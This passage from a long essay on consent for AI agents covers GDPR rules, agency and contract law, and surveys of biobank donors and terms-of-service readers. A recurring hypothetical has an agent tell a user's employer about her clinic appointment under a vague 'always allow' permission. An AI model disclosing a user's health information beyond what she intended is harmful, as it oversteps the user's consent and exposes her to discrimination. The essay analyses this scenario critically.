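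The rules are stricter about conflicts of interest, as when a firm acts for one client against another. Clients can consent to many conflicts, and large firms often ask new clients to sign an advance waiver for conflicts that have not arisen yet. According to the comment on the conflicts rule, a waiver's effectiveness depends on how well the client reasonably understands its material risks. A "general and open-ended" waiver will ordinarily be ineffective, because the client is unlikely to have understood those risks.

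A waiver is more likely to hold if the lawyer describes the types of future work that might cause a conflict and the harm that might follow. If the client already knows a particular type of conflict and agrees to it, the waiver will ordinarily be effective for that type. It also helps if the client often hires lawyers, gets a separate lawyer's advice about the waiver, and limits it to matters unrelated to the current one.

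Experience does not by itself make a party's broad consent informed. In *Sheppard Mullin v. J-M Manufacturing* (2018), a law firm told a manufacturer that conflicts might arise and obtained a broad waiver, but did not reveal that it already represented one of the manufacturer's opponents in other matters. The Supreme Court of California held that the manufacturer had not given informed consent, even though it was a sophisticated company.

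Someone who presses "Allow Always" in a shopping app has almost none of these protections. She has no adviser and little experience with AI agents, and the screen may not describe any type of disclosure. By analogy with the California case, a company that already knows its agent discloses more than users expect should tell new users this before asking for permission.

But a person who signs an advance waiver gives up a right to loyalty, whereas most of an AI agent's messages are attempts to do what the user wants. Implied authority is the better comparison for those messages, and it gives the agent more latitude. The strict rule on waivers fits best where the company wants to use what the agent has read for the company's own benefit.

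### Consent under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies directly to companies that offer AI agents to people in the EU. It requires a legal ground for every use of personal data. Consent is one such ground, but only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

"Specific" here refers to the purpose of the processing, not to each act, so one consent can cover many messages if they all serve the purpose the user agreed to. "Arrange my restaurant bookings" states a purpose, but "Send messages on my behalf" describes only a means, which could serve almost any purpose.

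A company may use ordinary personal data without consent when this is necessary to perform a contract with the user, which would probably cover giving her name to a restaurant. Health data is one of the "special categories" that the GDPR protects more strictly, and contractual necessity is not among the exceptions that permit its use. If the company relies on consent instead, the consent must be explicit and concern specified purposes.

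The EU's Court of Justice interprets the term "health data" broadly. In the *Lindenapotheke* case (2024), it held that the information customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online is health data, even if the medicines need no prescription. A calendar entry for a clinic appointment very likely counts too, on that reading. A general permission setting with no reference to health would be a poor basis for disclosing that entry.

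The GDPR relaxes the requirement of a specific purpose for research. Recital 33, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, states that researchers often cannot fully identify their purposes when they collect data, so people should be able to consent to "certain areas of scientific research" if the research meets recognized ethical standards. This resembles the broad consent that the US Common Rule allows for stored samples. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, wrote in its 2020 guidelines on consent that the recital does not remove the requirement for specific consent and should be interpreted more strictly when the data is sensitive.

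The developer of a personal agent cannot rely on Recital 33 when the agent runs errands for users, because errands are not scientific research. The reason behind the recital also applies poorly, since an agent, unlike a biobank, can usually reach the person concerned within seconds.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the UK's version of the GDPR, listed several new risks in a January 2026 report on agentic AI, including that companies will define their purposes too broadly to leave room for open-ended tasks and that agents will use or infer special category data without anyone intending it. It also said that organizations remain responsible for the agents they develop or deploy. The report sets out early thinking and is not formal guidance, so it does not specify how narrow a standing permission must be.

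The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that too many prompts could make users indifferent and might fall short of what regulators expect under the GDPR.

The EU's AI Act does little to fill the gap. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Act covers most AI agents, but most of its substantive obligations apply only to "high-risk" systems, and many agents don't fall into that category. Those obligations will not take effect until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

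### Whether software can consent for its user

An agent that browses the web also encounters other companies' requests for consent, such as cookie banners. It can easily click "accept", but whether the click counts as the user's consent under the GDPR is disputed.

Freiberger (2026), in *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, proposes a tool that would make routine consent choices according to the user's privacy profile and pass unclear or risky ones to the user. Because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given and specific, Freiberger argues that the tool should support the user's decisions and not act as a legal proxy. The user would set up the profile, decide the important cases and be able to review the rest. But a tool that accepts analytics cookies on a news site without asking is making that decision for the user, even if its designer calls it support. The proposal leaves open who is responsible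 if the tool misreads a policy.

Treating the click as valid has some support. Under the GDPR, consent requires a statement or a clear affirmative action, which can include choosing technical settings under Recital 32. On this view, the user acts when she sets up the profile, and the software only transmits her choice. The European Commission moved in the same direction in November 2025, when it proposed letting people give or refuse some kinds of consent through automated, machine-readable signals.

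The main difficulty is that consent must be informed. Under Recital 42, the person should know at least which organization will use her data and for what purposes. A user who set up a profile in March does not know which sites her agent will visit in June. If she had sent a human agent, the law of agency would often treat her as knowing what he learned. No such rule attributes a program's "knowledge" to its user, and even the rule for human agents was not designed to decide whether someone has consented to the use of her data.

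Letting software refuse is easier to justify, because a refusal does not have to be specific or informed and the user can reverse it later.

### Applying rules for people to a company's product

An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency law that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) explain in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it.

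If Muse was Robb's instrument, then legally he sent the message with his address himself, using a tool, and he cannot argue that an agent exceeded its authority. He could still bring a complaint against the company that made the tool, but he would need to show that the company owed him a duty.

The company is probably not his agent either. In *Johnson v. Priceline.com* (2013), customers of a travel website argued that it had acted as their agent when it found them hotel rooms and kept part of the price they had bid. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the customers had no right to control how the site found the rooms. Genasci Smith and colleagues likewise think courts are unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies behind AI agents, since agency requires the principal's control. A future claimant could reply that she controls an AI agent much more closely than a bidder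 controls a website, since she can give it new instructions while it works. But she directs the software, not the company that trains it and decides what its settings mean.

The table separates the settled rules from their extension to AI agents.

| Rule | Where it is settled | Status for a company's AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| An agent may do what she reasonably believes the principal wants | Human agents in US law | Analogy |
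| An agent may not use confidential information for herself or others | Human agents in US law | Analogy, unless a court treats the company as an agent or a statute imposes the duty |
| Open-ended advance waivers are ordinarily ineffective | Lawyers' conflicts of interest, in states that follow the Model Rules' comment | Analogy |
| Consent must be specific and informed, and explicit for health data | Companies subject to the GDPR that rely on consent | Applies directly, but how precise a standing permission must be is unsettled |
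| Consent may cover an area of research | Scientific research in the EU | Does not apply to errands |

Desai and Riedl argue against applying agency law directly to software. A human agent stays within her authority partly because she could be dismissed or sued, and neither threat affects a program. They would instead use agency law to identify the harms to avoid, and use engineering to prevent them. The interfaces that connect an AI agent to other services can limit what it can do, and training can make its outputs more acceptable. They also want developers to train for the duty of loyalty, because computer science's theory of agents has no equivalent.

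This approach is practical, but an interface can distinguish between services more easily than between messages. The restaurant booking and the message about the clinic could both be sent from the same email account. To tell them apart, the system has to judge whether this user would want this message sent to this person, as the Restatement requires of a human agent.

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that Congress impose a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers. Companies could use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use. Companies would also need the user's affirmative consent before certain high-stakes actions or in sensitive domains defined by statute. Genasci Smith and colleagues reject a general approval requirement because it would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

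The proposal would begin with sectors that are already regulated, such as health care and finance. Its first version might not cover a general-purpose agent that tells an employer about a user's clinic visit, because the agent reveals health information but its developer is not a health care company. The AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner released in June 2026, would prohibit agents from benefiting their providers to the user's detriment. The message to the employer would not break that rule, because the provider gained nothing from it. A human assistant who sent the same message would breach two less prominent duties, to stay within her authority and to act with reasonable care.

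## What donors say when the uses are named

Several of the rules for general permissions depend on what a reasonable person would expect a permission to cover. Surveys can show whether people who agree to a whole class of uses still agree when a specific use is named, though they can't determine what is reasonable. Researchers have tested this mainly on people deciding whether to donate to biobanks.

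### Seven uses of a donated sample

*The moral concerns of biobank donors* (De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2016) reports a June 2014 survey of a nationally representative panel of US adults. About 1,600 people answered, 60% of those invited. They first read a short description of a fictional biobank and of "blanket consent", under which the biobank could use a sample in any of its researchers' studies, though it could not predict what those studies would be. A committee would check that each study was well designed, protected donors' privacy and would help society. This version therefore included some of the oversight that usually distinguishes broad consent, but it set no limits on the subject of the research.

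Respondents then rated, on a six-point scale, how strongly they agreed that they would donate tissue and medical information for "any research study that it allows, without further consent from me". At this point 68% agreed. Most seem to have understood the description, since they correctly answered an average of 5.1 out of six true-or-false questions about it.

Next they read that biobank research might lead to treatments for diseases such as cancer, but that some of it might conflict with a donor's religious, cultural or philosophical beliefs. They rated their willingness seven more times, each time supposing that researchers might use their sample for one named purpose.

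| Purpose named | Would still give blanket consent | Change from 68%, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Safer and more effective abortion methods | 49.5% | −18.5 |
| Patents and profits for commercial companies | 55.2% | −12.8 |
| Vaccines against new biological weapons, which might require the government to develop such weapons | 56.5% | −11.5 |
| Genes that make some people more violent | 58.1% | −9.9 |
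| The evolution and origins of ethnic groups | 64.0% | −4.0 |
| Growing human organs in pigs for transplant | 64.2% | −3.8 |
| Stem cells with the donor's genetic code | 70.1% | +2.1 (not statistically significant) |

These averages don't show how many people refused at least once. Of the 1,083 respondents who had agreed at baseline, 762 (70.4%) refused in at least one scenario. The other 321, about a fifth of the whole sample, never changed their minds.

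A biobank could not solve this by excluding one controversial topic, because different people objected to different uses. Opposition to the abortion research closely followed people's views on abortion, while patents and biological weapons put off people of all political leanings. Even the stem cell research, which had no significant effect overall, drew less support from conservatives and from people worried about privacy.

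### Interests beyond the donor's own welfare

De Vries and colleagues call donors' moral, religious or cultural concerns about how others use their donations "non-welfare interests." Welfare interests concern harm to the donor herself, such as a leak of her medical records. The Havasupai donors and the pacifist who objects to military research on her unnamed cells both have non-welfare interests.

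Like donors, an AI agent's user can object to a use of her data that doesn't harm her. Suppose an agent gets its user a discount by giving her shopping habits, without her name, to a tobacco company's market researchers. She may lose nothing and still object because her father died of lung cancer.

*Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent* (De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2016), a second paper on the same survey, argues that information about possibly objectionable uses is material to the decision to donate, so consent given without it is not truly informed. Neil Manson's point that people can regret a valid consent partly answers this, since it means the 762 changes of mind do not by themselves invalidate any consent. But a biobank can foresee that some donors will object to commercial use and can warn them in one sentence, so it has little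 excuse for not doing so.

The results are less direct evidence about the scope of consent. Respondents said whether they would give blanket consent knowing that a certain use was possible. They were not asked whether a biobank that went ahead with that use without telling them would have exceeded their permission. The survey is still relevant evidence under Tom Dougherty's due diligence principle, because a biobank that knows of it has reason to doubt that everyone who signs a general form intends to permit abortion research, and could ask about this at enrolment.

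### Choosing among consent policies

Respondents also judged five ways of asking for consent. They could call any number of them unacceptable, and chose one as the worst.

| Policy | Unacceptable | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket consent | 43.6% | 37.8% |
| Blanket consent, with a warning that some research may raise moral concerns | 28.1% | 4.2% |
| Blanket consent, with easy access to information about current projects and the option to withdraw | 29.2% | 6.2% |
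| Blanket consent, except for types of research that the donor rules out from a list | 34.9% | 6.8% |
| Separate consent to each study | 43.0% | 45.0% |

Together, 83% chose one of the two extremes as the worst. Those are roughly the two options that Matt Robb's screen offered him.

The respondents' dislike of separate consent may not carry over to agents, because the respondents had read that separate consent would be expensive, might tire donors and could make many studies impossible. Only the risk of tiring people clearly applies to agents.

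Willingness to donate also did not reliably indicate what people thought of the policy. A third of those who had agreed to donate under blanket consent called the policy unacceptable. This fits an earlier review of US research, cited by De Vries and colleagues, in which slight majorities supported broad consent when it was the only choice offered, but only a minority favoured it when there were alternatives. Similarly, a user who clicks "always allow" may only have preferred it to the other option offered.

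The number of uses a person objected to also mattered. Those who chose blanket consent as the worst policy had refused in an average of 3.6 of the seven scenarios, compared with 2.1 for those who chose separate consent. Which uses they objected to made little difference.

### An experiment with frozen eggs

*Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* gives more support to general permission. Langford, Demaree-Cotton and Johnston recruited 300 people in the UK and analysed the answers of the 225 who passed checks on attention and comprehension. Each participant read one of three versions of a story in which Jane agrees to donate her surplus frozen eggs to research. In the first, she receives full details of the studies that will use her eggs. In the second, she learns only the general area of research and that the studies are approved. In the third, she learns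 nothing about the nature or quality of the research.

Participants rated whether Jane's consent was valid, sufficiently informed and free. The average score out of 7 was 6.49 with specific information, 5.79 with broad information and 4.87 with none. Everyone who read the specific version agreed that her consent was valid, as did 88% of those who read the broad version and 72% of those who read that she had been told nothing.

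The broad version also differed from the last one by assuring Jane that the research was approved and that researchers would conduct it safely, fairly and responsibly. Its higher score may therefore partly reflect trust in whoever approved the studies.

Participants then read either that Jane's eggs went to research or that a regulatory technicality prevented the donation and she discarded them. The outcome had a large effect. Ratings of Jane's autonomy averaged 5.46 when the donation went ahead and 3.96 when it did not, and ratings of how well she had been treated morally averaged 5.63 and 4.76. When the donation went ahead, participants rated Jane's autonomy about as highly with broad information as with specific, and clearly lower with none. When it did not, the amount of information made no significant difference to either rating.

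Langford and colleagues see this as preliminary support for broad consent. UK guidelines require details of a specific project, so a woman may have to discard her eggs if no suitable study is recruiting when she takes them out of storage. A rule meant to protect her autonomy then prevents her from doing what she wants. An agent that loses a restaurant booking while waiting for its user to approve sharing her name would frustrate her in a similar way.

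But the argument relies on knowing what the person wants. Jane wanted to donate her eggs to research, and no version of the story had researchers use them for something she opposed. The experiment therefore supports acting on a general permission when the result is what the person hoped for. The invented message telling an employer about a clinic visit did not fulfill any wish of the user's.

### What patients mean when they approve

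Interviews show that the same person can both approve and object. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* reports interviews with 13 members and nine representatives of German patient organizations, most of which deal with rare or chronic diseases. Twelve of the 22 spoke in favour of broad consent for reusing medical data. Some wanted to give something back, and others pointed out that research on rare diseases needs all the data it can get.

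As they went on, many criticized the features that define broad consent. A majority did not want to agree without knowing the purpose of the research. They also disliked how long the permission could last, up to 30 years in Europe. One representative suggested renewing consent every five years, partly because AI might by then identify patients from data that are anonymous today. One member would not give "complete carte blanche" but was fairly willing to give more limited consent if the information was good.

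The interviewees' approval was mostly for sharing data in general, and they often criticized broad consent itself. A single yes-or-no survey question could have counted many of them as supporters. The members all came from organizations that run their own patient registries, so they were probably more favourable to sharing data than most patients.

The researchers propose "dynamic broad consent". A patient would give general permission at the start, and an app would then tell her about finished and planned studies and let her withdraw from any of them.

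### How consent can seem valid and its use objectionable

A person can consistently believe that Jane's broad consent was valid and that some uses of her eggs would wrong her, because the second belief may be about what her consent covered or whether the use is right.

Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2021), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, found that ordinary people judge consent valid based on whether the person was capable of making an autonomous decision, not whether she actually made one. Whether she did appears to affect how wrong they think the resulting act is. On this view, a competent adult who signs a form without reading it has given valid consent, but a researcher who takes advantage of that may still act wrongly.

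In an earlier article, *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) reported that most laypeople, unlike most philosophers, think consent is compatible even with fraud. This may help explain why 72% of participants accepted Jane's consent when she had been told nothing. Some reasoned simply that she had consented in writing. Langford and colleagues suggest that people may have two concepts of consent, a superficial one that requires only saying yes and a deeper one that requires a morally meaningful choice.

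To show that users accept an agent's disclosures, a company would therefore have to describe those disclosures and ask users about them. Showing that users regard "always allow" as valid consent would not be enough.

### How far the results can be trusted and extended

All of these donations were hypothetical. People may refuse in a survey and agree when a nurse asks them, or the reverse. De Vries and colleagues doubt that real decisions are a better measure of what people want, because patients in a clinic may feel pressured to donate or overwhelmed by a long form.

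The wording of the US survey may also have encouraged refusals. Respondents had just read that some research might worry donors, and some scenarios included a reason to object, such as the possibility that research on violence would increase prejudice. The 70.4% figure also counts anyone who refused in even one of the seven scenarios. If each willing respondent had a 5% chance of refusing at random in each scenario, about 30% of them would have refused at least once. But neither random answers nor a general effect of the warning can explain why far more people refused for abortion research than for stem cell research. The scenarios were also plausible. The Conversation's *Americans want a say in what happens to their donated blood* reports that a biobank researcher confirmed to the survey team that such studies could use donated samples or data.

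The size of the effect varies between studies. In *Do People Care What's Done with Their Biobanked Samples?*, Tomlinson, Kaplowitz and Faulkner (2014) surveyed 683 people in Michigan. Describing morally troubling projects made fewer of them willing to give broad consent and made the rest less confident in doing so, but more than 85% remained willing.

Naming a purpose can also reassure people. Kataoka, Koike and Sawai (2025), in *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research*, asked 326 people about donating cells to grow brain organoids, small pieces of laboratory tissue that resemble parts of the brain. At first, 78 people said they would not donate. When they saw a list of purposes, such as developing treatments for brain diseases, only 34 rejected all of them. But just 15% of the 326 were willing to donate unconditionally to an institution that would decide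 for itself how to use the cells and might make organoids from them. The study had no comparison group that had not heard about organoids, so it is unclear how much of the reluctance was about organoids and how much was about broad consent.

Tissue samples also differ from an agent's disclosures, which usually identify the user. De Vries and colleagues see no reason why moral concerns about samples would not extend to data, but personal information raises further worries about who receives it. In *Biobanking knowledge and donation willingness among musculoskeletal patients in England*, the main concern about giving blood was fear of needles, while the most common concern about sharing clinical information was that it would reach other agencies, such as the police, social services or local councils.

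The share of people who press "always allow" but would refuse some disclosure if an agent named it could be higher or lower than the 70% found among donors. It could be higher because a disclosure can get the user fired or put her in danger, while research on an unnamed sample almost never harms the donor. It could be lower because the user benefits directly from the errand, while most donors get nothing from the studies that use their blood.

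## What people understand when they accept terms of service

Most respondents in the US biobank survey had read a short description of the biobank and could answer questions about it. By contrast, studies show that people usually accept a company's terms of service without reading them and know little about what companies do with their data. Critics conclude that their consent is worthless. But most people think that someone who accepted unread terms consented to them, and courts usually enforce such terms.

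### How few people read the terms

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, measured how often people who shop for software online open the licence agreement. From a record of every web page that a large panel of US households visited in January 2007, they picked out visits to 66 software companies that posted their licences online but did not make customers open them. The companies that charged for their software received 120,545 visits, and visitors opened a licence in 55 of these. Even among the 3,534 shoppers who started to check out during the month, only six had opened one.

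Even shoppers who opened a licence can't have read much of it. They kept it on screen for a median of 29 seconds, while the average licence had 2,277 words and would take eight to ten minutes to read. The published version of the study, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), covers 90 companies and also found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 open the licence.

The study tested the "informed minority" argument, which economists and judges have used to defend unread terms. The argument is that a few careful readers protect everyone else, because a company that cannot tell who reads will avoid terms that drive readers away. How many readers this takes depends on the cost of fair terms. Suppose 100 people want a $100 program, and fair terms, such as a year of free support, cost the company $20 a copy. Ignoring its other costs, the company keeps $8,000 if it offers fair terms. With harsh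 terms it keeps $10,000, minus $100 for each reader who walks away. Fair terms therefore earn it more only if more than 20 of the 100 customers would read the harsh terms and leave. Bakos and colleagues base the figure of about 20% on the usual price of support contracts, and it is some 200 times the share of readers they observed. So few readers would not make fair terms more profitable, though a company may still offer them to protect its reputation.

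Bakos and colleagues left out companies that required customers to click "I agree" to a licence before paying, so their figures don't show what people do when they must accept the terms to continue. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) tested this in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* by inviting 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, according to Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*.

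In a study by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, participants signing up for a service called NameDrop could skip the privacy policy with a "quick join" option, and 74% did. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which takes about half an hour to read. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which take 15 to 17 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The 93% who agreed to the terms allowed NameDrop to share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and promised to "immediately assign their first-born child" to the company. The study reports that 98% of participants missed these clauses. Many described such policies as a nuisance that got in the way of using the service.

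In a later version of the experiment, 83.4% of participants accepted terms that demanded a kidney or another body part, according to York University's *service agreement sees internet users consenting to give up a kidney* (2022). That version also warned that NameDrop's data sharing could affect users' eligibility for jobs, loans, insurance, university places and foreign travel.

People lose little by missing the clauses that demand a child or a kidney, because no court would enforce them. The clauses about sharing data with employers are more worrying, since a real company could pass on the data and the user might never find out why she didn't get the job.

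People also miss terms that would benefit them. Ayres and Schwartz recount in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* that the software firm PC Pitstop once offered a reward in its licence to anyone who read it. Four months passed before a customer claimed the $1,000.

### What people know about the use of their data

A person who never reads the terms may still know roughly what they allow. Few people read a car rental contract, but most know they must return the car and pay for any dents. *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) examines whether people have this kind of knowledge about their data. The survey covered a nationally representative sample of 2,014 US adults in August and September 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

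Respondents marked 17 statements about companies' practices and the law as true, false or "don't know." Turow and colleagues gave an F to anyone with nine or fewer correct answers; 77% of respondents got an F, and only one got an A.

Most people (71%) knew that a website can collect information about visitors who haven't registered. Only 44% knew that a site with a privacy policy may still share their information without their permission. Only 18% knew that HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, does not stop health apps from selling users' data to marketers. In the clinic example, HIPAA applies to the user's clinic and insurer, but not ordinarily to the developer of an agent that reads her calendar. If she thinks the law protects facts about her health wherever they are, she may see little risk in connecting the calendar.

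Turow and colleagues argue that consent also requires people to believe they have a real choice. In the survey, 91% wanted control over what marketers can learn about them online, and 79% had come to believe they have little. Turow and colleagues call the 74% who agreed with both statements "resigned". Resignation helps explain why people hand over data they would rather keep. About half of respondents (47%) said they would give a supermarket personal information for discounts. Of these, 81% were resigned, while only half accepted the idea of trading data for benefits.

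Only 5% of respondents both passed the test and were not resigned. Turow and colleagues conclude that individual consent to the commercial use of data is unworkable. The original report, *Americans Can't Consent* (2023), discloses that Facebook paid for the survey with an unrestricted grant, though Facebook is unlikely to have wanted this conclusion.

The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The test included questions about whether travel sites must list the lowest air fares and whether some cities ban the police from using facial recognition. Someone can get both wrong and still understand a request to share her shopping history with one supermarket. Neil Manson points out that all consent involves some ignorance, and the facts she is missing here have little to do with what she is permitting. A person who feels powerless against marketers in general can also still turn down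 a loyalty card. The survey is strong evidence against inferring agreement from a long policy, but much weaker evidence against relying on someone's answer to a clear question about a single use.

### Whether people think unread terms bind

Most people don't regard their acceptance of terms as meaningless, even though they neither read the terms nor know what is in them. Many think that consent is still valid even when it was obtained by a lie.

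In the main studies of *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers gave people short stories in which someone lies to get another person's agreement, knowing that person would refuse if told the truth. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how far the deceived person had consented. The average was 73 for homebuyers whose seller falsely denied that the house had termites, 73 for a volunteer whom a researcher had misled about the purpose of a study, and 67 for a patient whose surgeon had lied about whether insurance would cover an operation.

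Respondents did not think the lying was acceptable, and they did not count every "yes" as consent. In one pair of stories, a man gets a woman to sleep with him either by lying about being married or by threatening to reveal her embarrassing secret. Respondents rated her consent at an average of 76 after the lie and 31 after the threat.

People did think some lies reduced consent, but not always the lies that mattered most to the person deceived. In one story from an experiment with 604 people, Brett volunteers to let a professor examine him in front of medical students because he wants to be useful. In one version, the professor lies about whether the students will learn anything new, which is what Brett cares about. In the other, the professor promises to examine Brett's abdomen but examines his ears instead, which makes little difference to Brett. Respondents saw less consent in the second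 version. Sommers concludes that people give more weight to whether someone knew what kind of act they were agreeing to than to the facts that would have changed that person's mind.

Explaining judgments of consent by "what kind of act it was" risks being circular, because the phrase could simply mean "whatever makes people deny that there was consent". Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, therefore looked for an independent measure in how people describe actions. Only one of two linguistic tests predicted people's judgments of consent.

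If Sommers is right, whether people think the user consented to the clinic message may depend on how they describe it. Someone who sees it as one more message sent on her behalf could say she consented, however much she minded, while someone who sees it as giving her medical information to her boss could say she never agreed to that. Onora O'Neill similarly argues that people consent to acts under a description, but here the description that matters may be the observer's rather than the user's.

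Furth-Matzkin and Sommers studied unread contracts in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud*. In their main story, a car dealer tells William that a payment plan has no fees and shows him a flyer for "No Fee Financing". William signs without reading the contract, which charges him $2.99 for each payment he makes, or several hundred dollars over five years. They gave the story to 57 members of the public and a similar number of students and graduates of Harvard and Yale law schools.

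| Statement | Members of the public who agreed | Legally trained people who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A court would probably make William pay the fees | 84% | 51% |
| William consented to paying the fees | 62% | 38% |
| It is fair to make William pay the fees | 32% | 21% |

The groups are small, and they differ in more than their knowledge of the law. Still, the first column shows that many people who thought it unfair to hold William to the fees also thought he had consented to them. They treated whether he had consented and whether holding him to the fees was right as separate questions, much like the donors who accepted a general permission but objected to some of its uses.

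Another experiment, with 151 people, compared three versions of such stories. When the contract disclosed the fee in a sentence the customer had not read, respondents rated the customer's consent at 4.98 out of 7, whether or not the seller had lied about the fee. When the seller lied and the contract did not mention the fee, the rating was 2.48.

The legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan writes that most people see consent to standard terms as less meaningful than consent to terms they have negotiated, so these findings don't mean that people think a signature settles everything. The findings also don't show that people are right to feel bound. Courts often release a customer from a contract the seller obtained by fraud, whatever the fine print says, so many respondents probably underestimated William's chances.

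That mistake discourages people from objecting. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers asked 100 people what they would do in the customer's position. When the contract disclosed the fee, 73% said they would just put up with it, and 10% mentioned legal action. When it did not, 15% said they would put up with it, and 57% mentioned legal action. Few of those who felt bound by the contract planned even to complain to the company or warn other customers. A company therefore can't infer from a lack of complaints that its customers accept what it does under the terms.

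### Facebook's experiment on its users' moods

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw on its site. Some saw fewer of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and others saw fewer that contained negative words. Facebook researcher Adam Kramer and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly less positive posts, with about one fewer positive word in every thousand words.

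None of the users knew about the experiment. Kramer and his colleagues wrote that it was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, and that accepting the policy, as everyone does when opening an account, constituted "informed consent for this research".

This general permission for data use was presented afterwards as consent to a particular experiment. In January 2012, Facebook told users in its policy that it would use their information to provide its services, but it did not mention research. *Forbes* later reported that Facebook added the word "research" in May, four months after the experiment. The company replied that it had always asked permission to use people's information to provide and improve its services.

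Even a policy that mentioned research would not have fully covered the experiment, because it described what Facebook did with people's information, while the experiment changed what they saw. The current Common Rule similarly allows broad consent for reusing information or samples, but not for doing something new to people.

The Common Rule did not bind Facebook, a private company. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided its ethics committee did not need to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment itself. The journal's editor later published a statement of concern that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

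A better defence of the experiment does not rely on the policy. Facebook constantly adjusts which posts people see, the likely harm was small, and users who knew about the experiment might have written differently. An ethics committee might have waived consent on those grounds. But then the committee's judgment would have justified the experiment, and no independent committee had made such a judgment.

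On Sommers' account, people could well see Facebook's experiment as a different kind of act from the one its users had agreed to. Most of Sommers' respondents thought that a research volunteer had consented even though the researcher lied about the purpose, but that volunteer knew she was taking part in a study, whereas Facebook's users thought they were reading news from their friends.

### Llewellyn's defence of unread terms

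Karl Llewellyn, the American legal scholar who led the drafting of the Uniform Commercial Code, gave the strongest defence of unread terms in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960). He conceded that customers do not assent to the individual clauses in a standard form. In his view, they assent to the few terms they have discussed, such as the price, and to the general type of transaction. They also give a "blanket assent" to the seller's other terms, provided these are not unreasonable or indecent and do not undercut the reasonable meaning of what the parties discussed.

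Despite its name, this is closer to broad consent than to blanket consent, with reasonableness as the limit and judges to enforce it.

The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on anyone reading the terms. It also explains why not reading them can be sensible. A shopper who spends ten minutes on a software licence will probably find nothing she can change, and she would have to do the same for every other program she buys. She knows the form contains terms and leaves the details to the company, much as a donor leaves the choice of studies to a biobank's committee. US courts reason similarly. According to Bakos and colleagues' summary of the law, buyers have a duty to read standard forms, and courts treat them as having agreed to the reasonable terms whether or not they read them.

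The weak point is that the company writes the terms and customers have to go to court to show that one is unreasonable. William's story suggests that they often won't try.

Section 211 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) sets a similar limit. A customer who signs a standard form generally adopts all its terms, but subsection 3 excludes a term from the agreement if the company has reason to believe that the customer would not have accepted the form had she known it contained that term.

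According to the official comment, a company may have reason to believe this if the term is bizarre or oppressive, if it largely cancels something the parties expressly agreed to, or if it defeats the main purpose of the transaction. The case against the term is stronger if it was hidden or the customer never had a chance to read it.

NameDrop's claim to its users' first-born children obviously fails this test. Its right to share data with employers is harder to judge, because the company could point out that many websites share data with other businesses. But people join a social network to talk to their friends, and NameDrop could easily have guessed that many would stay away if they knew they might lose a job by joining.

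### The clinic message under section 211

Suppose the terms of service for the user's agent include this sentence, which she never read: "The agent may use information from your connected accounts to answer messages on your behalf." The company relies on that sentence as her consent to both the restaurant booking and the message to her employer.

On Llewellyn's account, she assented to a type of service, an assistant that handles bookings and routine correspondence. The sentence is a reasonable part of that service, since no assistant could answer messages without using any information. The restaurant booking is well within what she accepted.

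Under section 211, whether the terms cover the message to her employer depends on what the company had reason to believe about her. If the terms had stated, "The agent may tell your employer about your medical appointments", the company would have had good reason to think that a typical user would refuse, because the term is oppressive and offers almost nothing to someone who wants help with her correspondence. The term would therefore probably not become part of the agreement.

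The real sentence is harder to challenge because it is vaguer. Section 211 removes terms from a contract, not individual uses of them, and hardly anyone would reject an agent because it may use information to answer messages. The user therefore has to argue that the company is reading a second, hidden term into the sentence. A court could accept this argument, or it could reach the same result by interpreting the sentence narrowly, since courts often resolve unclear wording against whoever wrote it. Either way, general wording should not give the company a permission it could not have obtained explicitly.

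A second difficulty is that the test depends on whether she would have rejected the whole form. A user who relies heavily on her agent might dislike the term about her employer and accept it anyway, particularly if every competing agent had the same term. Some respondents in the biobank survey likewise accepted a consent policy they disapproved of. If the company had good reason to expect users to accept reluctantly, section 211 would not remove the term, even though most users objected to it.

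The message to the employer probably falls outside the agreement, but the user's case depends on how a court reads one vague sentence. This prediction also relies on analogy, because courts have applied subsection 3 mainly to insurance policies.

Llewellyn's argument is also limited when a company applies it to disclosures, because he was writing about sales, where unread terms mostly allocate costs, such as who pays if the goods arrive damaged. Sommers points out that consent in contract law lets people take on obligations, while consent to surgery, research or a police search gives up a right against interference. Letting an agent reveal a medical appointment is more like giving up such a right. People can sensibly let a company decide who pays for return postage, but it doesn't follow that they let it decide what their employers learn about their health.

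### From terms of service to permission prompts

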